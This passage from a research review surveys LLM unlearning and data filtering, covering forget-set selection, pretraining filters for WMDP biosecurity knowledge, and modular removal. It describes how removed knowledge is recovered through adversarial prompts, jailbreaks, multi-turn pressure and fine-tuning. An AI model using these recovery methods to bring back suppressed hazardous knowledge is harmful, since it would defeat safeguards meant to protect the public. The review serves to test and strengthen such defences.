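The search results contained enough of the songs for UNDIAL to work. SimNPO also ran with gentler settings. It made one pass through the forget set and weighted the forget loss an eighth as much as the retain loss, while UNDIAL made two passes and weighted them equally. The evaluation-aware sets were also larger, so they got more training steps. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the evaluation-aware set was more than ten times as large. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was only about a third larger than the larger BM25 set, yet it suppressed 100% of the requested text, compared with 16.7% for the BM25 set, so size isn't the main explanation there.

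No combination in the table comes close to suppressing only the requested works. Under UNDIAL, even the evaluation-aware set, which contains only the requested text, suppressed other works about as much as the BM25 set did. One likely reason is that every run used Wikitext as the retain set. Wikitext contains few song lyrics, so it did little to train the model to keep reciting other songs. Adding other songs to the retain set seems the obvious remedy, but Jha and colleagues kept that set the same across runs to isolate the effect of the forget set.

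Precision did affect general ability. On all three models, UNDIAL did less damage to general test scores with the evaluation-aware set than with any of the three search-based sets. The larger BM25 set, from the mixed corpus, caused an average drop of 5.3 points, while the evaluation-aware set caused none.

These searches used the full text of a work as the query, and the goal was to stop word-for-word recitation. Someone who wants a model to forget beekeeping has no such text to use as a query. But many documents state the same facts about beekeeping, so missing some of them may matter less than missing a verse.

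### Omitted facts and facts the model never learned

*Confess What You Know* tests both kinds of selection error in a controlled way. It takes 20 of TOFU's invented authors and uses 15 questions about each. The model learns the answers to ten of the questions. The forget request includes five of those ten, omits the other five, and in one version adds the five facts that the model never learned. The unlearning method is gradient ascent without a retain set. After 60 steps, the model gave the correct answers these probabilities:

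| Facts | Before | Five learned facts per author in the forget set | Five never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested and learned | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but omitted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

After a model unlearned five facts about an author, the other five became less probable, but hardly more so than facts about unrelated authors. A keyword list that misses a subtopic may leave the model's knowledge of it similarly intact.

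Adding facts that the model never learned barely improved forgetting of the requested facts, but it cut the probability the model gave to correct answers about other authors from 0.658 to 0.412. The model's replies still contained nearly as much of those correct answers as before, with the share falling from 0.640 to 0.609.

The paper explains the damage with a first-order approximation. After one step of gradient ascent with learning rate η on a forget set F, the loss on any other set D changes by about

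$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_F(D)\approx\eta\,\langle g_F,\,g_D\rangle$$

where g<sub>F</sub> and g<sub>D</sub> are the gradients of the loss on the two sets. If they point in similar directions, training against F also makes the model worse on D. The gradient from the never-learned facts overlapped much more with that of the other authors than the gradient from the learned facts did. This makes sense, because the weights contain no such fact to erase, and the update instead weakens whatever the model uses to answer questions of that kind.

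NPO wouldn't automatically avoid this. Its weight W compares the current model with the original one, so W starts at 1 for every passage, whether or not the model knows the content.

The finding about omitted facts seems to conflict with Patil and colleagues' results, where forgetting spread to facts left out of the forget set. But their model also lost related knowledge outside the topic. The forgetting of the omitted facts may have been part of this broader loss, in which case the two studies agree.

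### Asking the model what it knows

The paper's remedy, CONFS, builds the forget set from the model's own answers. It prompts the model five times to recall everything about a person. GPT-4o then splits the replies into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value. If a value has further details, such as a book's publication year, CONFS queries the model for those too. It turns every fact into a question, prompts the model with it five times, and discards the fact if the answers contradict it too often.

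The paper measured precision and recall against the 400 original questions and answers about the 20 authors:

| Forget set | Items | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 392 | 0.094 | 0.177 |
| Broad open questions | 4,000 | 0.258 | 0.158 |
| CONFS without follow-up questions or the consistency check | 634 | 0.178 | 0.345 |
| CONFS with follow-up questions only | 757 | 0.227 | 0.375 |
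| Full CONFS | 300 | 0.430 | 0.378 |

Most of the gain in precision comes from the consistency check, which removes more than half of the items without measurably reducing recall. The absolute figures are low partly because the matching rule is strict. An original answer that states two facts counts as missed if CONFS covers them in separate questions. In more than half of the misses, the set contained at least part of the answer.

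Damage also rose with the share of facts that weren't in the original data. The free-recall set (91%) raised the loss on other authors by 3.53, the set from broad questions (68%) by 0.31, and the CONFS set (54%) by 0.11. The three sets also differ in size and style, so they can't establish a precise relationship, but the order fits the controlled experiment.

The benefit was smaller for real people. In tests on ten public figures, the score on direct questions about the target after gradient ascent was 0.060 with CONFS and 0.065 with the forget set from the earlier method, which asks broad questions. With NPO, it was 0.080 for both sets. Perhaps the earlier method already elicits mostly true statements about famous people, which would leave little for the check to remove.

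Building a CONFS set takes about four minutes per author on one chip, so computing time is no obstacle for a list of names. Whole domains are harder because the method needs facts that fit the pattern of subject, relation and value. The paper leaves procedural knowledge to future work, but much of the dangerous knowledge that WMDP stands in for is procedural.

### Facts from which the model can infer the target

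A model that no longer knows that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it knows they have the same father. Adding every fact that allows such an inference to the forget set would make the selection very broad. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* measures how broad it has to be.

The DUMIC method starts from a target fact and prompts the model for related facts to find chains that lead from the target's subject to its object. It also reads possible links from the model's internal activations, which uncovers some chains that don't appear in the model's answers. Another language model then checks whether each chain implies the target.

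A chain fails if any one of its facts is missing, so the forget set doesn't need all of them. DUMIC picks the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain:

$$C^{*}=\arg\min_{C}\sum_{t\in C}u(t)\quad\text{such that } C\cap P\neq\varnothing\ \text{for every chain } P$$

Here u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t. The method therefore prefers to remove facts of which the model is less sure.

The paper tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels, with two models of about 30 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. The results for NPO with a retain loss show the trade-off most clearly. Both scores run up to 1, and the second measures how often the model still gives its original answers to nearby questions that it should keep:

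| Forget set | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: nearby knowledge | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: nearby knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and selected supporting facts | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |

The sets for Qwen held 100, 236 and 616 examples, so part of the difference could come from size. Size doesn't explain all of it, because adding supporting facts still had an effect in the paper's comparison of two sets of 236 examples each. For NPO with a retain loss, forgetting rose from 0.716 to 0.883 and nearby knowledge fell from 0.924 to 0.891. For gradient ascent, forgetting rose less, from 0.871 to 0.926, and nearby knowledge fell more, from 0.857 to 0.745.

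However, the forgetting score favours the broader sets. It measures the model's confidence in the supporting chains, not in the target fact, and counts a chain as broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong. A forget set that contains those facts is bound to score well. A more convincing test would have the unlearned model try to infer the target fact and record how often it succeeds.

The approach also worked less well for larger requests. On Qwen, the average forgetting score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. A technical domain contains thousands of facts. At 80 seconds per target on Qwen, searching for the chains alone would take days on a similar setup.

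### Harmless questions that share a word with the target

A particular risk with keyword matching is that a model learns to fail on the listed words themselves, which the studies of invented authors and fictional families can't detect. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* with four real topics, including the Challenger disaster of 1986. Some of their questions use "Challenger" in an unrelated sense, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep, a point on the ocean floor.

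They first trained Llama 3.2 3B with fairly ordinary data. The forget set held direct questions about the disaster, and the retain set held questions about related subjects. The retain set had no questions that used "Challenger" in another sense, and none about the shuttle's earlier flights. These are the percentages of harmless questions that the models still answered correctly:

| Method | Questions sharing a word with the topic | Other facts about the shuttle | General knowledge |
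|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70 | 44 | 86 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 42 | 0 | 64 |
| NPO | 58 | 16 | 85 |
| PDU | 64 | 12 | 87 |
| RMU | 56 | 0 | 84 |
| JensUn | 64 | 0 | 88 |
| JensUn++ | 70 | 0 | 87 |

PDU adjusts the balance between forgetting and retention during training. JensUn trains the model to refuse forget-set questions and to keep its original predictions on the rest. JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' improved version.

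Five of the six methods lowered scores on questions that share a word with the topic. The scores move in steps of two points, which suggests the test has about 50 questions, so the drops for PDU and JensUn amount to perhaps three questions each. The drops for gradient ascent, RMU and NPO are larger. Scores on facts about the shuttle fell even more. General knowledge scores stayed almost the same for every method except gradient ascent, so a test like MMLU would not have shown most of the damage.

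The model unlearned with RMU failed on every question containing "Challenger" with a capital, including harmless ones, but was unaffected by "challenger" in lower case. Asked directly about the disaster, it revealed only 4% of the target facts, but this rose to 80% when the test also included indirect questions that never named the topic. These results are what one would expect if the model had learned to react to the word, and they support Dang, Hoang and colleagues' comparison with backdoor triggers. However, the forget set consisted of short questions about one event, and a set of long documents on a whole domain would give the model many more words to react to.

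Peleg and colleagues then trained the models on their own data, SUITE. Its forget set adds reversed questions, which give the fact and ask for the topic. Its retain set adds harmless questions that share a word or sentence pattern with the topic, and questions about the shuttle's other flights. In the strictest test, a fact counts as forgotten only if no version of any question reveals it. With NPO, the share of facts the model still revealed fell from 96% to 12%. With gradient ascent, it fell from 16% to 4%, and the score on harmless questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, close to the original model's 51.1%.

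Not every result improved. NPO's score on harmless questions fell from 40.8% to 39.8%, and RMU still revealed every fact in response to at least one version of the question. SUITE also changes several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of the harmless questions that share a word. The reversed questions probably account for most of NPO's better forgetting, since the share of facts it revealed on such questions fell from 92% to zero.

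### Doing without a list

*GRACE* doesn't rely on keywords, because it searches for texts whose weight updates resemble those of a few examples. It could in principle reject a document about Challenger Deep that a keyword search would accept. The gradient analysis in *Confess What You Know* gives some support to this approach, since the overlap between updates predicted which facts would be damaged. But someone still has to supply good examples, and the search would probably miss a subtopic that none of them resembles.

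Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, turn the problem round. They specify only what the model should keep, such as medicine, and make it forget everything else. The forget set is text that the model itself generates without a topic. The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\Vert\,p_u\big)-T\log V$$

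where p<sub>u</sub> gives every token the same probability, T is the length of the text and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Lowering the loss moves the model's predictions towards random guessing. At the same time, ordinary fine-tuning on 52,000 medical instructions preserves its ability to answer medical questions. If the predictions for a prompt are close enough to random, the system returns a fixed refusal instead of gibberish.

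When four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters were trained to forget everything outside medicine, jailbreak prompts obtained harmful answers at most 0.3% of the time. When the models instead unlearned 40,000 listed examples of harmful questions and answers, jailbreaks succeeded 21–42% of the time. Average accuracy on medical exams stayed within about three percentage points of the original models. A list of harmful examples evidently misses material that forgetting everything outside medicine covers. However, Eraser, a list-based method that adds random text to the harmful examples during training, held jailbreaks below 1% on one of the four models.

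The test measured harmful answers, so it doesn't show whether dangerous knowledge remained in the weights. Sasaki and colleagues also say that the method suits specialised systems better than general assistants. It has a further problem for biosecurity, because a model that keeps medical knowledge will keep a good deal of virology. The boundaries of what to retain are disputed, as are the boundaries of what to remove, and the disputed topics may be the same.

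### How wide to cast the list

In these experiments, most of the gain in forgetting came from the most relevant additions to the forget set. With NPO and a retain loss on Qwen, the 136 supporting facts that DUMIC selected raised the forgetting score by 0.33 and lowered nearby knowledge by 0.06. Adding the other 380 raised forgetting by only another 0.06 and lowered nearby knowledge by 0.28. A growing keyword list probably shows a similar pattern, since the first terms are usually the most specific and later ones bring in more of the neighbouring subjects. Once new terms mostly match material that the set already covers or that belongs to another field, extending the list is likely to do more harm than good.

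It still makes sense to search widely, select strictly and drop content that the model doesn't know. There is also a stronger case now for a retain set that includes harmless documents containing listed words, especially documents on the subjects closest to the target. Peleg and colleagues' results suggest that leaving these documents out can damage the model even when its general test scores look fine.

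The effect of a gap in the list depends on the unlearning method. RMU can lower the exam score for facts that its forget set never mentions, so a short list may look sufficient even though the model may still answer correctly when a question avoids the listed words. Other methods, as SHRED seems to, remove little beyond what the texts contain, so each missing subtopic will probably show up in the score. The builder then knows where the list needs extending.

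Nobody has yet measured the best length for a keyword list. An experiment could apply a short, a medium and a long list to the same corpus, with the same unlearning method and number of training steps, and with settings chosen in advance. It would need separate scores for target facts that each forget set contains, target facts that it misses, and harmless questions that use the listed words. Without separate scores, a long list that disrupts the whole domain could look as good as a short one that removes the right facts.

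## Experiments that filter or label the training data before the model learns it

Filtering experiments can test whether a keyword list selected the right documents without using an unlearning method, which would also affect the score. Researchers remove every document that the list selects, train a new model on the rest, and test it on the target domain. If the model still scores well, the list missed too much. The filtered model is also a reference point for unlearning, which by the strict definition succeeds when the unlearned model is indistinguishable from one that was never trained on the target text.

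### The blocklist in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to testing a literal keyword list at scale. To build their "blocklist", they had Llama 3.3 70B extract terms from 15,231 of WMDP's biology papers, then judge whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They then dropped terms that were too common in general biology, keeping only the 6,178 that had at least 40% of their occurrences in the WMDP papers.

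The "strong" filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, which was about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a later phase with more scientific text. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase, but in the later phase it kept the matching documents that a classifier cleared, nearly half of them.

The classifier removed a document if any part of it had more than about a 1% estimated probability of being on target. In another version, O'Brien and colleagues raised this cutoff to 50% and used the classifier in both phases. The filter then removed only 0.94% of documents in the main phase and 2.02% in the later one. The classifier therefore rated only about one in nine matched web documents in the main phase, and about one in five in the later phase, as more likely than not to be on target. These figures are rough because nobody checked the classifier's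 accuracy on the training data itself, but they suggest that a list with thousands of specialist terms has low precision on ordinary web text.

The blocklist did better on labelled test documents, where its recall was 98%. Its precision was 58% on documents from the WMDP collections and 44% when the test also included web pages. More than a third of the test documents were relevant, a far higher share than on the web, so its precision would be lower in use. The recall is also less impressive than it seems, because the web pages in the test had all matched the blocklist before a language model labelled them, so the test can't count relevant pages that the list missed.

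Mentions of COVID-19 caused many of the mistakes. Even the weak filter removed a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic and a news story about oil prices.

*Deep Ignorance* took its terms from papers that experts had chosen. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead describes a handmade list of terms, such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator", for finding text about AI systems in conflict with humans. The goal was to match all 230 labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the training data. The list also picked up documents about ecology and military matters. Because the same 230 examples guided the list, matching all of them is weak evidence of its recall on other text.

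### What the filtered models know

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Before testing the models, they looked for ways to score well on the WMDP biology exam without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models that saw only the answer options all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly.

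They therefore used two stricter tests. One drops those 405 questions. The other hides the options and compares how probable the model finds each answer on its own. Guessing gives 25% on both. The figures are percentages, and the general average covers MMLU and three tests of language and common sense:

| Main phase | Later phase | Harder questions | Hidden options | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
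| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

Every filtered model scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden. The blocklist evidently caught most of the text that a model of this size would have learned the answers from.

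Filtering with the blocklist alone worked nearly as well as adding a classifier. The classifier made no consistent difference to the target knowledge. It seems to have helped general ability a little, but most of the gain in the average score comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The paper gives two LAMBADA scores for the unfiltered model, 47.1 and 51.9, so much of that gain could be noise.

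The filtered models scored well above chance when they could see the options. On the full exam, the model trained with the blocklist alone scored 39.9%, compared with 52.8% for the unfiltered model. Relevant documents that the filter missed may explain some of the above-chance score. But the near-chance results with hidden options suggest that the model mostly ruled out wrong answers using ordinary biology and clues in the wording.

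Researchers usually expect WMDP accuracy to fall towards 25% after unlearning, but a model that never saw the selected text can score about 40%. The RMU models in earlier sections scored around 31%, though they were different models with different training, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an unlearned model that scores far below a matching model trained on filtered data has probably lost more than the target knowledge. This fits the earlier explanation that RMU causes a breakdown across the whole topic.

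### Fine-tuning and comparison with unlearning

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with applying Representation Rerouting, which they call Circuit Breaking, to the unfiltered model after training. Before any attack, Circuit Breaking lowered scores more when the options were visible, and filtering lowered them slightly more when the options were hidden.

The difference was much larger after fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens from the WMDP biology papers, over ten times as much as the models protected after training. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' WMDP scores.

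Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage.

Filtering may also be less durable in other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that relatively little fine-tuning could reverse it in models trained on protein sequences. Adding active suppression during training may make the removal more durable. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also ran gradient ascent at intervals to suppress medical knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as a model protected by filtering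 alone to match an unfiltered model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 80,000 of the documents that the classifier rated most likely to be on target. The models learned less of the exam material from these documents than from the same amount of text from the WMDP papers. The papers had an advantage because the exam questions came from them. Even so, text that a blocklist and classifier pick from a general corpus may contain less relevant knowledge than papers chosen by experts, which could make it a weaker forget set too.

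### SGTM and tolerance of labelling errors

When a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as it would from any other text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that tolerates such misses better. Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM) keeps the target text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a small set of weights, which the researchers delete afterwards.

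SGTM divides the training text into three groups. Text confidently labelled as target material updates only the removable weights. Text confidently labelled as harmless is processed with the removable weights switched off, so the other weights learn to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole model normally. After training, the researchers set the removable weights to zero.

The method still works when the labelling misses some documents, because of an effect called absorption. Once the removable weights have specialised in the target domain, unlabelled text from that domain mostly updates those weights too. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly different texts changed each group of weights.

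One experiment tested the effect of labelling errors by training a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish was deliberately left unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million tokens of it without masking. After the removable weights were deleted, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas all of it would have with ordinary filtering.

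They then varied both kinds of error, which correspond to low recall and low precision in a keyword list. SGTM generally removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the labels caught every Spanish story, and its advantage was especially large when they caught 40–80% of them. SGTM also left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did, though this gap narrowed as the labels got worse.

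A second experiment used a more realistic source of labels, Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared SGTM with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a wide filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The figures show how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same performance, so a higher figure means more knowledge lost:

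| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Wide filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The figures are negative because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on more general text. The wide filter damaged neighbouring subjects much more than the narrow one did, but it removed hardly any more biology. Extending a keyword list into those subjects could have a similar effect.

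All three methods were far more durable than RMU. An unfiltered model unlearned with RMU regained its original performance on biology after 50 steps of fine-tuning. The model with the narrow filter took 325 steps, and the model with the wide filter and the one trained with SGTM each took 350.

SGTM seems well suited to keyword labels. Documents with many listed terms could go in the target group, a sample of documents without any in the harmless group, and uncertain cases could stay unlabelled. None of these studies tested this, and the errors of a keyword list may be harder to handle than those in the Spanish test. Unlabelled Spanish stories are much like labelled ones, but a keyword list systematically misses documents that describe the domain in different words, and these may not resemble the labelled texts enough for absorption to work.

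The evidence also comes from very small models, which are too weak to give meaningful results on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text.

### GRAM and partly labelled data

In July 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog presented Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a related method that handles several domains at once (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*). GRAM adds a small module to the model for each sensitive domain and directs most of what the model learns about that domain into the module. A company could then switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

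In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. They labelled each text by the dataset it came from, not by keywords. For example, the virology papers came from a biomedical archive and the cybersecurity papers from subject categories on a preprint server. These labels are probably much cleaner than those a keyword search would produce.

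With a domain's module removed, the model performed about as well on that domain as a model trained without the domain's data, and it resisted fine-tuning about as well. One training run produced five such configurations, while filtering needed five runs. Fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of unlearning a finished model with Max Entropy.

Roland and colleagues then hid half of the labels. Filtering and GRAM both had to train on the unlabelled half, but GRAM kept all its modules active so that the relevant one could absorb the knowledge. They scored the models by a "compute ratio", the share of an ordinary training run's compute needed to reach the same performance. On the domains meant to be removed, filtering scored 0.85 and GRAM 0.60. With half the target text unlabelled, filtering evidently removes little of the knowledge and GRAM removes considerably more.

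A score of 0.60 should be compared with the score of a model that never saw the topic, not with zero. In an experiment with children's stories on 48 topics, Roland and colleagues found that filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because stories on different topics share most of their language. Fine-tuning on those topics raised the score to 0.87. For models unlearned with Max Entropy, it raised the score from 0.84 to 0.98. Filtered models also learn from the fine-tuning data, so only improvement beyond theirs suggests that unlearning left knowledge in the weights.

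As in the Spanish test, the missing labels did not depend on what the texts contained. Keyword lists make errors that do depend on the text, a kind that Roland and colleagues leave to future research.

### Using a filter's selection as a forget set

Filtering, SGTM and GRAM all require control of the original training, so someone who has only a finished model can't use them. Each full run in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and frontier models need far more computation.

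The documents selected for filtering may also make a poor forget set. A filter needs high recall, since the model can learn a fact from any copy that remains, while precision matters more for a forget set. If only one in nine matched web documents is on target, unlearning with all the matches would mostly train the model against ordinary medical text and news. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier findings that unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so even a correct match may contain a lot of material that the model should keep. A classifier could therefore be essential for building a forget set even if it makes little difference to filtering.

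O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers could test how close unlearning with a keyword-matched forget set can bring the unfiltered model to one that was never trained on the material. They could run unlearning on documents that the blocklist selects, once with the classifier and once without it, and compare both results with the filtered model.

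## Tests that try to bring the removed knowledge back

A model that has lost its knowledge of beekeeping should fail questions about it however they are worded, and have to learn the subject again from scratch. Researchers test this by changing what they ask the model or by training it further.

These tests can prove that knowledge was only suppressed, but not that it was removed, because a stronger test might still recover it. A fact that returns without the test supplying it must have stayed in the weights, unless the model could guess it. Each test also needs a control, ideally a model that never learned the material, to show how many answers a model can get right by guessing or by learning from the test itself.

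### Rephrased questions and adversarial prompts

Rephrased questions test whether the model forgot a fact or only stopped answering one wording of the question. Peleg and colleagues' RMU model revealed most of the target facts only when the test included indirect questions. Adversarial prompts are a stronger test because they are designed to extract the answer. They matter most to a company that keeps its model's weights private, since its users can change only the prompt.

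In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, after training it on TOFU's 200 invented authors. Microsoft Research presented the work to a wider audience in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). Two of the methods only add to the prompt, and their standard scores collapsed when the forget set grew to 10 or 20 authors. Gupta and colleagues therefore attacked only the other four, which change the model's weights. The attacked models had unlearned two authors, using the same 40 questions and answers that had been used to teach them about those authors.

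A separate model wrote prompts in eight styles and revised those that failed. A judge model then scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

| Method | Forget quality | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

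AltPO is a variant of NPO that also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the two authors. A value of 0.999 means the test found no sign of a difference, which is easier to achieve with only 40 questions.

The forget set was exact, so poor selection can't explain why the attacks worked. But the attack figures probably overstate how much knowledge survived. TOFU's answers often repeat much of the question, so a reply with the wrong birthplace can share most of its words with the right answer. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with this word overlap. A person who checked ten replies found that two of the supposed leaks were factually wrong, while one real leak had scored just below the threshold. The paper's main example is also easy to guess,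 since an author named Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City.

The study gives no attack score for a model that never learned about the two authors. If such a model scored 65%, NPO would have removed about two thirds of the knowledge that the attacks can detect, even though the drop from 87.5% to 72.8% looks small. Computing forget quality already requires such a model, so the comparison would have been easy to add.

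Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages and put them plainly to the same four unlearned models. Only 33 of 1,116 replies shared enough words with the correct answer to count as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. This may reflect the measure more than the models. If the researchers compared the replies with English answers, a correct reply in Arabic would have shared almost no words with them.

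Unlearning with a forget set selected by an English keyword list may leave much of a model's knowledge in other languages intact, because the weight updates that remove a fact can differ between languages. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) compared the updates that would make a small model forget that Paris is the capital of France. The update for the English sentence overlapped by about 50% with those for German and Spanish, but only weakly with those for Russian and Portuguese.

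### Longer conversations

Conversations test whether the kind of context that a normal user supplies can bring suppressed answers back. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tried this with the WMDP questions on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Zephyr-7B. In one group of tests, the model answered a question and then got a second chance. The researchers either asked it to reconsider or, if its answer was wrong, told it so and made it choose from the other three options. These are the results for Llama 3 in biology, as percentages correct:

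| Method | First answer | After reconsidering | Wrong answer ruled out | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 33 | 25 |
| No unlearning | 66.9 | 65.5 | 48.9 | 57.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 | 67.5 | 24.8 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 60.3 | 27.7 |
| NPO with retain loss | 25.4 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 30.0 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 36.8 | 55.2 |

Asking the models to reconsider roughly doubled accuracy for both versions of NPO, even though the request gives no information about the answer. With a wrong answer ruled out, the gradient ascent and NPO models did far better than guessing. The original model's score of 48.9% is lower only because it covers the harder questions that model had missed the first time.

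Much of the knowledge had clearly survived. However, these models' MMLU scores were close to guessing, so they would have failed any ordinary check before release. They had apparently lost much of their ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, and the second chance restored some of it. The results are therefore a poor example of unlearning that looked successful, but they show that a model can keep the target knowledge despite severe general damage.

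The RMU model kept its MMLU score, and the tests recovered almost none of the removed knowledge. When told it was wrong, it changed its answer only 18% of the time, while the original model almost always did. Pan and Wang interpret this as rigidity rather than removal. When they applied gradient ascent and NPO more strongly, those models also recovered less knowledge and changed their answers less often.

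In another test, the model first answered five other questions, with feedback after each. This raised the unlearned models' biology accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. For one Llama 3 model unlearned with NPO, five sociology questions helped as much as five biology questions, raising accuracy from 25.8% to about 33%. Its MMLU score rose too, so the conversation may have restored the ability to answer such questions more than any knowledge of biology. For the corresponding Zephyr model, the format mattered more than the subject. Its accuracy rose to 35.0% after multiple-choice biology questions but did not rise after the same questions without answer options.

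After five biology questions, the MMLU score of the Llama 3 model unlearned with RMU fell from 55.2% to 23.0%, whereas after five sociology questions it rose to 60.9%. The score was also 23.0% after cybersecurity questions, and it was the same with and without answer options, which suggests that the model had started to give the same letter every time. Mentioning the forgotten subject early in a conversation may therefore make the model unusable for the rest of it. If keyword matching makes the forget set too broad, harmless subjects might have the same effect.

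### Fine-tuning on text that lacks the answers

Fine-tuning on harmless text shows whether someone could undo the unlearning by accident, for example while adapting an open model to a new task. The text doesn't contain the forgotten facts, so any that return must still have been in the weights. Pal and colleagues saw facts return after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and O'Brien and colleagues saw the same with Wikipedia.

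*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, ranks the harmless text by how close it is to the forgotten subject. For WMDP, the closest text is loosely related to the forget set, the middle level covers general college biology, and the most distant is 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum placeholder text. None of it contains the information needed to answer the test questions. Models that had unlearned WMDP's biology papers regained some of the knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose data.

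*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this kind of recovery to syntax. That would fit Pan and Wang's results on Zephyr, where questions in the right format restored more knowledge than questions on the right subject. If syntax is enough to cause recovery, a developer can't prevent accidental recovery just by keeping the forgotten subject out of later training data.

### Fine-tuning on part of the forgotten material

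Training on some of the forgotten material is a stronger test, and a realistic one for open models, because an attacker will often have some text on the subject. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) fine-tuned an unlearned model on part of its forget set that never mentioned Hermione Granger, and the model produced her name again. This is good evidence that the name had been suppressed rather than removed, but it is not quite conclusive, since passages about her friends could help the model infer her name.

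Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, dealt with this problem by using facts that don't help to predict one another. One of their datasets lists 20th-century events and their years. They had the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so the retraining can't have taught the model the remaining years. If the model recovers them, they must have been in the weights all along, and the retraining only removed whatever was blocking both groups of facts.

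Their definition of removal follows the same logic. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the unlearned weights would look the same, apart from random variation in training, if the true answer had been different.

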